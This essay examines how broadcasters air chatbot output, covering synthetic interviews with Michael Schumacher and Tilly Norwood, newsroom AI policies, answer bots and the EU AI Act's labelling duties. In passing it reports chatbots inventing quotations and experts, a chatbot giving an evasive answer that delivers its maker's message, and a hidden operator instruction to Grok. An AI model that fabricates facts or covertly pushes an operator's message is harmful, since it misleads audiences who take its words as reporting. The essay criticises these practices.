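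In April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* published, without permission, an interview with the racing driver Michael Schumacher in which a chatbot had written his answers about his health and his family. Schumacher has not appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013 left him with a severe brain injury. The cover promised the first interview with him, and a smaller line said it sounded "deceptively real". The magazine revealed the chatbot's role only inside the issue. The publisher, Funke, apologised and dismissed the editor, and Schumacher's family later received €200,000 in compensation.

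*Die Aktuelle* did by far the most harm, because it deceived buyers about a living man who could not answer for himself. Acosta's audience knew that Joaquin Oliver was dead and that they were hearing a program. All three interviews still fail the test for the same reason. Their audiences were meant to learn what Joaquin thinks about gun laws, what Szymborska thinks of Han Kang and how Schumacher is, but the programs had no access to any of this. Joaquin died seven years before Acosta's interview, and Szymborska died twelve years before Han Kang won the prize.

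Permission from a family or a foundation matters because an unauthorised imitation of a dead person would usually hurt relatives most. But permission doesn't make the chatbot's output evidence of what the person would have said about a later event, because the relatives don't know that either.

The best argument for the Parkland interview is that the parents were making a political appeal, and many campaigns have imagined what the dead would say. The Olivers had already used a recreation of Joaquin's voice in calls to members of Congress. Used in a campaign, the recreation is openly the parents' message. But when a journalist interviews the avatar, the questions suggest that someone is there to give his own answers. Manuel Oliver could make the case for stronger gun laws himself, and viewers who disagreed could argue with him without seeming to argue with a murdered teenager.

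### What an interviewer has to find out first

Before broadcasting an exchange with a chatbot, a producer needs to know who wrote its hidden instructions. The version of Norwood that gives interviews is a separate product called "Talking Tilly", and Alston notes that Particle6 has announced bookings for it at conferences and events. Van der Velden calls the character "autonomous". The Ankler's *A Fascinating, Unsettling Conversation with Tilly Norwood's Creator* reports that she had earlier promised it would soon be able to think on its own. People still decide what the program is for and how it should describe itself, even if they don't type its replies.

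The replies give some hint that the company put its own message into the chatbot's instructions. In November 2025, in a Sky News interview that Central FM carried, Van der Velden insisted that Norwood was "not meant to take jobs in the traditional film". Ten months later, the reply to Conti was that the film was "not about replacing anyone", though he had not asked about that. The model could also have picked up the message from press coverage, so a producer should ask for the instructions in writing and tell viewers if the company refuses.

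The producer also needs to know whether anyone scripted the replies. Audiences can't tell by listening, as Liz Ruskin (2023) of Alaska Public Media showed. She and the writer Don Rearden broadcast a polite conversation about what human creativity has that AI lacks, then told listeners that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had written both sides of it. Ruskin acknowledged that the questions were close to the ones she had meant to ask. The demonstration worked because they disclosed the script, but a listener who switched off before then would have taken Bing's sentences for Rearden's opinions.

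Asking the same question several times helps reveal a script. Word-for-word repetition suggests prepared text, although a program set to always pick the most likely words will also repeat itself. Varied wording with the same message suggests instructions that fix the content but not the wording. Questions the maker could not have expected, such as Conti's plain question about the cast, work even better.

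A producer should find out whether a person is operating the chatbot during the interview. A silence like the one that followed Conti's first question could come from a slow connection, faulty speech recognition or someone approving the replies, and viewers would draw different conclusions from each.

Finally, the programme must record how many takes it made and what it cut. Television editors routinely trim pauses, which rarely matters with a human guest. If Morgan's editors had trimmed the silence and the first answer, the chatbot would have appeared to understand Conti immediately. Melas told viewers that she had called more than once, but her remarks, as Austin quotes them, don't make clear whether the answers on air came from one call or several.

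### Asking ten times

Retakes matter because a chatbot's replies vary. Suppose a chatbot gives a striking reply, such as that it longs to be free, one time in ten. A producer who asks once will probably get a duller reply. The chance of missing the striking reply ten times in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so a producer who asks ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of getting it at least once. That chance rises to 88 per cent with 20 tries and 95 per cent with 29.

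The calculation assumes that each try is a fresh conversation, so that earlier replies can't influence later ones. Melas found that the program kept no memory of their earlier calls, which means retakes take almost no effort. Unlike a film star, a chatbot won't object to hearing the same question 29 times or complain if the programme broadcasts only the oddest answer.

Retakes also reduce what a viewer can learn from the broadcast reply, though the clip looks the same however many there were. Suppose a viewer thinks it equally likely that a chatbot gives a certain striking reply half the time or only one time in twenty. If the producer asked once and got that reply, it was ten times as likely to come from a chatbot that gives it half the time (0.5 divided by 0.05), and the viewer can be about 91 per cent confident that such replies are common. If the producer asked ten times and showed the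 best result, a chatbot that rarely gives the reply would still have produced it about 40 per cent of the time. The ratio falls to about 2.5 and the viewer's confidence to 71 per cent. After fifty tries the ratio is about 1.1, and the clip tells the viewer almost nothing about how common the reply is.

A programme that airs a chatbot's answer should say how many times it asked the question and how often it got that answer. A presenter can say "We asked this ten times and got that answer once" in about four seconds. Viewers should still not conclude that the true rate is 10 per cent, because one occurrence in ten tries is compatible with anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. To describe the chatbot's usual behaviour, a programme needs many more tries, and it should decide how many before it sees the results.

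Selection can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. Norwood had been giving a series of interviews. If a fault as obvious as the switch to Chinese occurs in 5 per cent of interviews, a series of twenty has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one such fault, and people will share that interview. Morgan's programme posted the clip on X under the word "EXCLUSIVE", with an invitation to watch the full interview that evening. Most people who saw the clip therefore saw the character at its worst and learned little about how it usually performs.

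### Arguments for and against

The main argument for these interviews is that they let the public see a system's limits for itself. Millions of people use chatbots, and a presenter who exposes a chatbot's faults on television may teach them more than a warning would. Conti's exchange supports this argument. He asked an ordinary question, got an evasive answer and refused to accept it, and anyone watching could see how to do the same.

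But the limits viewers saw may not last. In October 2025 Michigan Public (2025) reported that it was unclear whether Norwood could perform scenes with other actors, because its clips showed only monologues to camera. Less than a year later the character was holding conversations with two people at once. Viewers who learned in September 2026 that AI guests sound robotic may be badly prepared for one that does not. Coates's lesson is likely to stay useful for longer, because it was to check the program against something outside it, however convincing it sounds.

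The first objection is that the interviews give companies free publicity. Bryant (2026), in *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Stuns Piers Morgan After Glitching Mid-Interview*, reports that CNN and CBS News also had time with Norwood to ask about a coming project, and Euronews describes the Morgan appearance as promotion for the character's first feature film. The glitch spread the film's name much further than a smooth interview would have, and it gave Van der Velden another chance to call her product autonomous.

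Most interviews with film stars are advertising too, but audiences tolerate them because a star may say something unplanned, has to stand by it the next day and can contradict the studio. Norwood's unplanned remark that the whole cast was digital was the nearest equivalent, and it is worth reporting only after Particle6 or someone who worked on the film has confirmed it.

Critics also object that the interview format gives a computer program authority it has not earned. Sean Astin, president of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that Norwood "is not an actual human performer", as Michigan Public quotes him. TechRadar's *Tilly Norwood is no more an actress than ChatGPT is a person* similarly criticizes a television anchor for casually calling the character an actress. Melas called Norwood "she" throughout her closing remarks, even while explaining that she had not been speaking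 to a human.

Defenders of the NBC item can fairly say that it fooled nobody, since Al Roker introduced it with "How bizarre is this?" and Melas was frank about the faults. But those faults were much of her evidence that the guest was AI. A programme that relies on glitches to remind viewers of this will lose the reminder when the next version stops glitching. With an on-air label, viewers would know that the guest is AI but not whose message it is delivering.

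A broadcaster can avoid most of these problems by demonstrating the program and interviewing its maker. Sky News's Dominic Waghorn asked Van der Velden the question about jobs, and she replied that she did not want Norwood to take real actors' work. If Particle6 later offers the character for parts a human actor would have played, a reporter can ask her about that answer.

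## What newsroom rules allow

News organisations with written AI rules let chatbot output reach the audience on one of four conditions. A subject exception allows it only when the story is about the output itself. Under a confirmation rule, journalists may follow up what a chatbot tells them, but they must base everything they publish on other evidence. A review rule lets a newsroom publish AI-generated text once a journalist has checked and approved it. A safeguards rule lets a program answer the audience without a journalist reading the answer first, as long as the newsroom restricts the program, tests it and keeps monitoring it.

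Most organisations use more than one of these, each for different material, and some have moved from one to another as the tools changed.

### When the output is the story

PBS, the American public television network, has the narrowest exception for stories about AI. Its memo *Applying Standards to Generative AI Tools* advises producers that generative AI might not suit news programmes, "except of course to cover the capabilities of such technologies". The memo is undated but probably from 2023, since it uses the old name of Google's chatbot, Bard.

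Ars Technica's policy, last updated on 22 April 2026, lets its writers reproduce output for demonstration or analysis when "AI output is itself the subject of reporting". They must set the output apart visually and put the disclosure as close to it as possible.

The German news agency dpa doesn't distribute editorial content produced entirely by AI. Its June directive (dpa, 2026) still allows it to document AI-generated material "from external sources" when that material becomes the subject of reporting, with a suitable disclaimer. This clearly covers Grok's posts to strangers on X. The directive is less clear about replies that a dpa reporter gets by questioning ChatGPT, because the model is external but the reporter prompted the output. Many good demonstrations, including Reuters' tests of Grok, use replies that reporters prompted, so a newsroom that borrows dpa's wording should specify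 whether the rule covers them.

The strongest argument for a subject exception is that a false reply does no harm to a story about how the chatbot behaves, as long as the newsroom tells the audience the reply is false. The exception also keeps chatbot replies out of stories where a false one would mislead people about something else.

### Testing the exception on a live question

In a radio item on whether chatbots invent sources, the presenter could ask a chatbot, live, to list three books by the programme's editor, who has never written a book. Listeners would learn whether it invents titles or replies that it can't find any. PBS, Ars Technica and dpa would all have reason to allow this item.

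The next day the same presenter covers a change in the tax rules and asks the chatbot whether a listener who sells old clothes online has to declare the money. Listeners want to know about tax, so the exception doesn't apply. The right answer depends on the country, the tax year and the amount, and confusion about place and date caused most of the errors in Full Fact's ten-week test. The presenter has no time to check, and a listener may act on the answer before it is corrected. If a producer has already confirmed the answer with the tax authority, the presenter can give the authority's answer instead.

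A story about people who use chatbots to fill in their tax returns is a harder case. The presenter may put a tax question to a chatbot on air because the reply is the subject of the story, but many listeners will still take the reply as tax advice. The presenter therefore needs to have the correct answer ready, preferably from a tax adviser in the studio, and must choose the question before the programme even if the reply is live.

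The exception is easiest to misapply in stories about AI. A presenter discussing automation might ask a chatbot how many jobs AI will destroy. Listeners want to know about jobs, and the chatbot's forecast is no better evidence than Tilly Norwood's remarks on the danger of extinction. PBS's wording excludes the question because the reply doesn't show what the technology can do. Ars Technica's excludes it because the story isn't about the output. A rule that allowed AI "in stories about AI" would permit it.

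An editor can usually decide by asking whether the item would still be worth broadcasting if the reply were false. The item about the invented books would be, but the forecast about jobs and Newsmax's definition of "class-based internationalism" would not.

The exception for output that is the subject of a story has a loophole, because an editor can make any output the subject by putting the chatbot in the headline, as in "We asked ChatGPT to write the budget". Ars Technica's examples, "examining what a model produces" and analysing how a system behaves, both involve some examination. Publishing one reply to one prompt seldom does, so the editor should also ask what readers would learn about the chatbot from the story.

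### Leads that need other evidence

The Associated Press (AP) published its first guidance on generative AI in August 2023, when, according to Fortune (2023), only a handful of news organisations had begun to set rules. Under Barrett's *Standards around generative AI*, AP staff could experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content, and they were to treat any output as "unvetted source material" subject to AP's usual sourcing standards. A reporter could therefore pursue a fact supplied by ChatGPT but not publish ChatGPT's wording. AP could run AI output that was the subject of a news story only if it was an illustration or artwork and the caption labelled it clearly.

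The German public broadcaster ZDF has a version that is easier to enforce, because an editor can check it by counting sources. *Guiding principles for the use of Generative AI* applies ZDF's two-source principle and adds that generative AI "does not count as a source". A reporter who has information from one official and two chatbots therefore has one source.

SWI swissinfo.ch (2025), the international service of Swiss public broadcasting, has a weaker rule. It never uses AI as the "sole research tool" for its journalism, and it leaves the critical review, further research and interviews behind a story to journalists. A reporter could meet the first part by doing a single web search after consulting a chatbot. The second part is stricter because it requires people to do the research behind the story. PBS goes further and says its producers should be able to identify the source of every asserted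 fact and explain why that source is reliable.

The main advantage of a confirmation rule is that reporters already know how to apply it. They treat anonymous tips the same way, following them up and publishing only what they can establish. The rule also lets reporters make use of what chatbots do well, such as finding the one Turkish article that debunks a conspiracy theory.

A ban on writing with chatbots still lets their words into reporters' notes, which is how false quotations attributed to Pierre Poilievre and Scott Shambaugh reached print. The BBC at first chose a stricter rule. Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance* reported that staff must not use generative AI for factual research or news stories. A ban on research would have stopped the invented Poilievre line, which came from a search for his recent remarks, but reporters would also lose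 the Turkish article.

IBC reports that the BBC has since updated its guidance after several months of pilots, some of which audiences saw. In one pilot, the BBC used AI tools to add subtitles to programmes on BBC Sounds, and Rhodri Talfan Davies, then its director of nations, called the accuracy impressive. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* adds that the new Editorial Guidelines, in force since 1 September 2025, put more emphasis on how programme-makers should use AI.

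### Text that a journalist approves

AP has also relaxed its position. *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (MediaPost, 2026), citing a July report by Digwatch, says AP journalists may now use AI for tasks including early-stage research, translation, transcription, document summaries, headlines and story summaries. A journalist must review every output, and AI may not replace original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement. Because audiences read headlines and story summaries, AP has replaced its ban on using AI to create publishable content with a review requirement for these items. The wording may have changed again, because *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (White, 2026) linked to an AP announcement of updated standards in October.

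dpa limits what journalists may put through the program in the first place. Every AI-assisted item has to begin with an original report that a dpa journalist has created, checked and verified. The program may then turn that report into an audio script, a set of questions and answers or a summary, and a journalist must review the new version and verify its facts before publication.

According to ABU's *ABC Expands AI Adoption with New Editorial Safeguards* (2026), the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) is trialling AI tools that convert its regional radio bulletins into online articles, with several layers of human editorial review before publication.

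Both organisations give the program verified text to rework, and this use is the best argument for a review rule. A reviewer can check each sentence of the article against the bulletin in seconds, and the audience gets news that had previously gone out only on local radio. When the program has answered a question from the open web, the reviewer has no original to compare it with and must do the full verification described earlier. A review rule for chatbot answers therefore requires the same work as a confirmation rule, unless journalists apply it loosely and approve whatever sounds right.

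Extra layers of review help only if each reviewer checks the article again. Suppose the program drafts 100 articles a week, five of them with a serious error, and each reviewer catches four out of five errors. One reviewer would miss about one error a week, and adding a second, equally careful reviewer would reduce that to about one every five weeks. But if the second reviewer assumes that the first has already compared the article with the bulletin, the second check adds almost nothing.

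Careful checking also takes time. In Cyber Daily's *ABC’s Anthropic partnership will see AI generate articles* (2026), the ABC says it hopes to reach a wider audience "without significantly adding to the workload". That will be difficult if each article needs several thorough reviews. The University of Sydney's *ABC will trial using AI for journalism* notes that plausible AI fabrications have already caught out busy professionals in law and medicine.

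Newsrooms can't yet hand the review to another program. The American news site Axios has an AI tool that suggests edits to reporters' copy. Axios's head of standards, Eileen O'Reilly, told CJR that in fact-checking tests the tool misses some errors and flags some correct statements as wrong. dpa also considers current AI tools unsuitable for the final fact-check.

Material can also pass review when an editor should refuse it for reasons other than accuracy. Sashka Koloff, the ABC's standards editor, told CJR about a documentary series on the crimes of the late entertainer Rolf Harris. Its producers considered recreating his voice with AI to read some of his letters. The words were genuine, so a fact-checker would have found nothing to correct. But a synthetic voice would have added a tone, perhaps of remorse or self-pity, that nobody had heard from Harris reading them. The ABC asked how it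 would tell the audience about the AI voice and whether anything could mislead or confuse viewers, and the producers decided to use real recordings instead.

### Answer bots

An answer bot is hard to fit within any of these rules, because its replies are not the subject of a story, no reporter confirms them elsewhere, and nobody reviews them before readers see them. Nine Publishing (2025), which owns *The Sydney Morning Herald* and *The Age*, has a general principle that there must "always be a human between any AI tool and our audience". A newsroom could hardly run an answer bot under that principle unless it counted the journalists who wrote the archive as the human in between.

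Other newsrooms use vaguer words. Laura Zelenko of Bloomberg News told CJR that nothing gets published there "without human oversight". An answer bot would break this rule if oversight means that a person approves each item, but not if it means that editors monitor the system. dpa requires final human review, which rules out the second reading.

The Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, offers a model policy that newsrooms can adapt. Its *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* allows chatbot replies to go out "without prior human review". A newsroom that adopts it promises that such tools have clear safeguards, that it has trained them on verified material and that its editors monitor them regularly. It also promises to test the tools for fairness and accuracy and to build them so that someone can turn them off or bypass them. Poynter updated its guidance in June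 2025, partly for people who build products such as chatbots in newsrooms (Poynter, 2025).

| Organisation and date | What may reach the audience | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AP, August 2023 | Facts found with a chatbot's help; AI-generated images | Facts meet AP's sourcing standards; the image is the subject and has a label |
| AP, July 2026 | AI-assisted headlines, summaries and translations | A journalist reviews all output |
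| PBS, undated | In news, output that shows what the technology can do | Producers fact-check any output |
| Ars Technica, April 2026 | Output that is itself the subject | Writers set it apart, with disclosure beside it |
| dpa, June 2026 | New versions of a journalist's own report; outside AI material that is the subject | Journalists review and verify new versions; outside material carries a disclaimer |
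| ZDF, undated | Content made with AI support | Editors check and approve it, except live subtitles |
| ABC Australia, July 2026 | Articles made from its own radio bulletins, on trial | Several layers of human review |
| Nine Publishing, November 2025 | Output that has passed through a person | Always a human between tool and audience |
| Poynter template, undated | Answer bots' replies | Safeguards, verified material, monitoring |

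ZDF's exception for live subtitles on broadcasts such as sporting events is a small precedent for publishing without review. It is fairly easy to defend, because the software is transcribing speech that most viewers can also hear, and deaf viewers might otherwise have no subtitles at all. But a person who asks an answer bot about a court case has no original to compare with the reply, unless the bot links to one and the person reads it.

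The best argument for answer bots is that people will ask a chatbot anyway, and one that draws only on checked journalism might make fewer errors than the general chatbots in the public broadcasters' study. A newsroom could not run such a bot if it had to review every reply. It could test the argument by putting the same questions to its own bot and to ChatGPT, and having journalists rate the answers without knowing which bot wrote them.

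Poynter's condition that tools be "trained on verified material" needs careful reading, because a newsroom bot usually runs on a general language model that someone else trained, and the newsroom only limits its searches to the archive. This keeps false blog posts and invented websites out of the search, but the model can still garble what it finds, as chatbots did with quotations from BBC articles.

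Accurate articles also go out of date. Copilot's outdated answer about NATO matched a CBC article, so a bot restricted to CBC journalism could have made the same mistake. A bot can reduce this risk by prioritizing recent articles, showing their dates, and declining to answer when it finds nothing suitable.

Monitoring can measure how often a bot is wrong, but most wrong answers will already have reached a reader. If editors check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. *Aftonbladet*'s bot has given seven or eight million replies, so a 1 per cent error rate would mean around 75,000 wrong answers. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, editors would need to check about 3,000 answers without finding an error, which would take 100 hours at two minutes an answer.

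A random sample from a quiet month also reveals little about the day of an earthquake, when chatbots do worst. Suppose a bot answers 10,000 questions a day and editors read 50 of the answers. If a confused story makes 5 per cent of that day's answers wrong, the editors have about a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong answer, but about 500 people will have received one. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the editors have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none of them, and 100 people a day go on receiving wrong answers.

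Editors can therefore do more by checking a larger sample of answers on fast-moving stories, or by switching the bot off for those stories and showing a list of articles instead. Reuters can shut down any AI tool, an ability that Jane Barrett, its head of product, calls the "kill switch". Readers shown a list lose only the convenience of a written answer, and the list satisfies even Nine's principle, because a journalist wrote and an editor approved every word in it.

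dpa's research assistant provides answers and brief summaries based on existing dpa reporting. When a journalist uses the assistant, the answer is a lead, and the journalist can open the dpa story behind it. If a client newspaper showed the same answer directly to readers, nobody would have done the review that dpa requires of its own summaries. The safety of an answer bot therefore depends partly on who reads its replies.

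### What researchers find in the policies

CNTI, an American research centre on news and technology, reviewed 30 research articles on AI governance in journalism in February 2026. Three of them, all peer-reviewed, compare newsroom policies directly and together cover 97 policies from 22 countries, the European Union and Latin America. CNTI found that newsrooms share an approach that prioritises openness about AI use, human supervision of tools and human checking of output.

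Few policies turn these priorities into instructions. CNTI notes that some refer to "proper" or "appropriate" uses without defining the terms, and that few include clear ways to check whether anyone follows them. Newsrooms had the same trouble with photo editing, where journalists and editors could disagree about what counted as "excessive" retouching. The better rules in the table avoid this because they depend on facts an editor can check, such as whether a journalist wrote the original report.

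The policies are weakest on tools that newsrooms buy from outside. They mostly cover the output, not the system that produces it, so they do little to address subtle bias. CNTI gives the example of a translation program that assumes doctors are men and nurses are women. For anyone broadcasting chatbot answers, the closest equivalent is a hidden instruction such as the one xAI gave Grok about media bias.

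Reviewing answers one at a time is a poor way to find a bias that shows up only across many of them. Suppose a program that summarises political debates opens with the government's argument in 55 per cent of cases and the opposition's in 45. Each summary may be accurate, so a reviewer would have no reason to reject it. A newsroom would need to check about 400 summaries for a 50 per cent chance of telling this pattern from an even split, and nearly 800 for an 80 per cent chance. It could run that test before buying a program, but few policies cover purchasing.

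Contracts with AI developers give newsrooms little protection. CNTI cites research by Piasecki and Helberger (2025), who examined the terms of 16 AI tools and interviewed newsroom decision-makers. Most of the contracts let the developer change the terms without notice. If the developer can also update the model at any time, a newsroom that tested a tool in January may be using a different model by June. Only the largest and richest organisations can realistically build their own tools.

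CNTI acknowledges that research on newsroom policies also goes out of date quickly, because it lags behind the policies, which lag behind the technology. Nearly all the early policies came from richer countries, and newsrooms elsewhere borrowed from them without always addressing their own problems, such as poor transcription in some languages.

### Do journalists follow the rules?

In a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey of 221 journalists in the Global South in late 2024, about 80 per cent said their newsroom had no AI policy. CNTI thinks the figure has almost certainly changed since then.

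Most of the evidence on whether newsrooms follow their rules comes from breaches that outsiders discovered. Reporters at *Ars Technica* and *Berlingske* broke their newsrooms' rules. The *Wisconsin State Journal* fired a journalist after a story included a business, its owner and a quotation that AI had invented. Claudia Báez, a member of CNTI's working group, reports that AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months at the Colombian newspaper *El Espectador*. These cases show that rules can fail, but not how often, because undiscovered breaches can't be counted.

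*The New York Times* warned its freelancers about using AI in May 2026, soon after correcting the Poilievre article. Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) reports that freelancers may not use generative AI to draft, edit or rephrase their copy, while staff have separate guidelines and approved tools. The ban does not cover the Poilievre error, which came from a staff member's research. dpa applies the same rules to staff and freelancers, and makes team leaders responsible for seeing that freelancers know them.

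CNTI cites a study of *New York Times* journalists' tweets by Lu, Wei and Liang (2025), which found that journalists generally follow social media policies even when these restrict what they can say. CNTI expects journalists to be as willing to follow AI policies. However, an editor can read a reporter's tweets but cannot see what the reporter typed into a chatbot at home, which weakens the comparison.

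Báez describes this problem in Latin American newsrooms, where journalists often use personal AI tools without oversight, sometimes free versions that don't meaningfully protect confidential material. Managers may add to the pressure to use AI. Semafor's *It’s bots vs. reporters at the AP* reports that newsroom leaders are friendlier to AI than most of their reporters, and that Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer, has repeatedly told staff that news organisations which don't embrace AI will almost certainly fall behind. A reporter who hears that every month will probably remember it better than a cautious policy read once a year.

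Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish news company Zetland, told CJR that its policy is "not at all important" and that he doubts anyone ever looks at it. He relies on shared practice and on discussions of how journalism's ordinary rules apply when AI is involved. This may work in a small company with a settled culture, though Ars Technica was a small, specialised newsroom too. Professional codes shared by larger groups of journalists are no easier to enforce, because they are voluntary. One of them, the American Society of Professional Journalists' code, is being revised for the first time since 2014, according to ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026).

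Some newsrooms are trying to make the rules harder to ignore. Reuters requires everyone to repeat its basic AI training each year, and a committee chaired by its editor-in-chief meets monthly to examine the tools that staff are using and building. La Silla Rota, a Mexican news organisation, has built a custom chatbot that answers its journalists' questions about when they may use AI. Journalists may well prefer it to a PDF, but a wrong answer could lead a reporter to break the policy unknowingly.

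Ars Technica now requires writers who use AI tools on a story to tell an editor, which gives the editor a reason to ask for the original page behind each claim. The editor still depends on the writer to remember, perhaps hours later, which notes came from the tool.

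## Telling the audience that a chatbot is speaking

Newsmax told viewers that a definition came from Grok, but not how the programme had worded its question, how many times it had asked, or whether anyone had checked the reply. Naming the chatbot is attribution, but disclosure also means telling the audience that software generated the material, how the newsroom obtained it and whether anyone checked it.

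A newsroom can also disclose that an answer came from a chatbot but not name the chatbot. If a caption reads only "AI-generated", viewers can't ask the chatbot the same question or complain to the company that runs it.

Attributing an answer to a chatbot or disclosing that AI generated it doesn't correct its errors. A presenter who introduced Gemini's mistaken advice on vaping as AI-generated would still have misled smokers, because listeners who know that an answer may be wrong don't know which part to doubt. The newsroom is responsible for checking which parts are wrong, and a good label includes what it found.

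### What a full disclosure contains

An editor can decide where each detail belongs by asking whether knowing it would change how a viewer understands the answer at that moment. Details that would change the viewer's understanding go on air, and the rest go in an online note, where a critic or rival reporter can use them to repeat the test.

| Detail | On air | In the online note |
|---|---|---|
| A program generated the words | Always, for as long as they last | Yes |
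| Product | Once, by name | Name, version and settings, including web search |
| Date | If the facts may have changed since | Date and time |
| Prompt | In short form | Word for word |
| Number of attempts | If more than one | All attempts, with every reply |
| Cuts | If they change how the answer comes across | All cuts |
| Check | Always, with the result | What the newsroom checked, and against what |
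| Synthetic voice or face | Always | How the newsroom made it, and with whose permission |

The date can matter more than it seems to. The outdated answers that chatbots gave public broadcasters about the Pope would have sounded less foolish, and misled fewer people, if they had appeared with the date of the information they were based on. For most recorded items, the presenter need only say "this morning".

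A newsroom usually can't see the instructions that a chatbot's operator has set, so it can't disclose everything that shaped an answer. It can say so in one sentence of its note to the audience. It should also keep the full reply, including anything cut from the programme, because companies change and withdraw their models, and a year later nobody may be able to repeat the exchange.

### Labelling rules at the BBC and Ars Technica

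The BBC distinguishes direct disclosure, which appears with the content, from indirect disclosure, such as a line in the credits or in a website's terms. Its advice to programme-makers, updated on 5 May 2026, requires direct disclosure if the use of AI risks materially misleading the audience, for instance because people could mistake artificial output for real. Direct disclosure is also required if AI produces output without a person's direct oversight or review, as with automatic subtitles on a podcast.

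The BBC generally holds that generative AI should not directly create content for news, current affairs and factual programmes, though it may allow exemptions through pilots. Those pilots also need direct disclosure when AI has had a material or significant impact on the content or its production. A newsroom must tell its audience if it publishes a whole article translated with AI, but not if a reporter uses an AI transcript of a press conference for research. Having an editor check the translation would not obviously remove the duty to disclose, because that duty depends on how much the AI contributed.

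A presenter who reads out a chatbot's answer could easily meet the condition about misleading people, since listeners tend to assume a presenter's words are the programme's own reporting. An answer bot meets the condition about oversight every time it replies.

The BBC leaves the wording of labels to consultation with its Responsible AI team, and its advice doesn't specify how often a presenter should repeat one. A programme can use a single label where AI helps with something that already needs one, such as a reconstruction of a real event, but the label must mention the AI if using it adds to the risk of misleading people. The BBC also wants to avoid disclosing AI use too often. In research for its labels, audiences wanted to know how and why AI was used and to be reassured that staff remained in control.

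Ars Technica requires the disclosure to appear as close as possible to the AI output, including synthetic audio and video in stories about AI. A website can do this with a shaded box. On radio, the nearest equivalent is to have a second person read the chatbot's words, so that listeners can hear where they begin and end, and to give the label right next to the answer rather than in the headlines ten minutes earlier.

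### Europe's law on AI-generated text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has made some of this disclosure a legal duty in the European Union. "Deployers", meaning organisations or people who use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes, must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly enough to cover politics, health, consumer safety and cultural developments open to public debate. One example is an AI-generated summary of a journalist's article about a town council's decision, published on a newspaper's website. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

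Most news organisations can avoid labelling text. The duty does not apply if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission expects a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spell-check, an automated review, a quick approval or simply having an editorial policy is not enough. If an AI tool makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. The public should also be able to find the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easily.

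ALIA, the media regulator that a Luxembourg bill would put in charge of enforcing these duties, says a qualifying review includes an identifiable person who proofreads and validates the text, the power to change or reject it, and a record of these interventions. A newsroom that keeps no such record may struggle to prove that a review took place. *Berlingske* published its article with the untraceable experts in May, before the duty began. Under the present rules, it would have had to explain how a reviewer examined the substance without noticing that two professors could not be found.

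Once some AI-generated articles carry a label, readers may assume that a person wrote any article without one. Under the exemption, though, an unlabelled article may be a machine's draft that an editor checked. The BBC's condition about significant impact is stricter, so its audiences can infer more from a missing label.

### Voices, avatars and answer bots

A separate part of Article 50(4) covers deep fakes, which are AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This part has no exemption for human review, so a station that checks every word a cloned voice speaks still has to label the voice.

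For the European Commission, a deepfake can depict someone who doesn't exist but plausibly could, so a realistic invented presenter can qualify. The Commission's examples include a newspaper podcast in which cloned voices of the regular presenters discuss the news with a guest. Clearly artistic or satirical works may carry a lighter label that doesn't spoil them, but the ordinary rule applies to creative works that are also informative. OFF Radio Kraków's interview with a synthetic Wisława Szymborska about the latest Nobel Prize would therefore probably have needed a full label.

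Neither duty clearly applies when a presenter reads a chatbot's answer aloud, which is the case that first raised this subject. The presenter's voice is real, so the reading isn't a deep fake. It may not count as published text either, because the guidelines define published text by its "potential readers". A screenshot of the answer shown on television fits that definition much better. A radio station could therefore argue that the law doesn't cover the practice most likely to make listeners mistake a chatbot's words for reporting.

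Responsibility for labelling depends on who controlled the system. A producer who prompts a chatbot for a programme makes the broadcaster a deployer. According to the European Commission, a broadcaster that only passes on AI content made by others is not a deployer. This would normally cover a programme that shows Grok's reply to a stranger on X. The Commission still strongly encourages such broadcasters to preserve existing labels, and other laws or professional codes may require a label anyway. An interview with an avatar is harder to classify, because the presenter's questions prompt the replies but the avatar's maker runs the software.

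The Act can also cover broadcasters outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will see the output. Posting a deep fake on the open internet can be enough. The duty does not extend to audiences reached through channels the broadcaster could neither foresee nor control.

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act mostly doesn't apply to answer bots, because a reply that only the person asking can see isn't published. Article 50(1) does apply, and requires a chatbot's provider to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A news organisation that develops a bot and launches it under its own name counts as a provider.

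For broadcasters, the most useful part of the guidelines covers people who miss the beginning. People must receive the information by the time they first encounter the content. If a broadcaster can foresee that some of the audience will join late, a notice at the start is not enough, and the broadcaster should add later ones where possible. Late joining is foreseeable in nearly all live radio and television. If 2 per cent of an audience leaves each minute and newcomers replace them, about 18 per cent of the people listening ten minutes into a chatbot interview will have missed the introduction (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

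The fine for breaking these rules can be up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is lower, so a local station with a turnover of €400,000 could be fined at most €12,000.

### The code of practice and the 2026 delay

Independent experts drew up a voluntary code to help companies comply, and the European Commission published it on 10 June 2026. According to Munch's (2026) summary, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories that use AI to make content commit to placing an icon or label where people will notice it straight away, and to embedding it in the content unless the interface can display it on top. They may add an audible notice. These rules suit television better than radio, which has nowhere to put an icon. The Commission supplies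 an optional EU icon in three variants.

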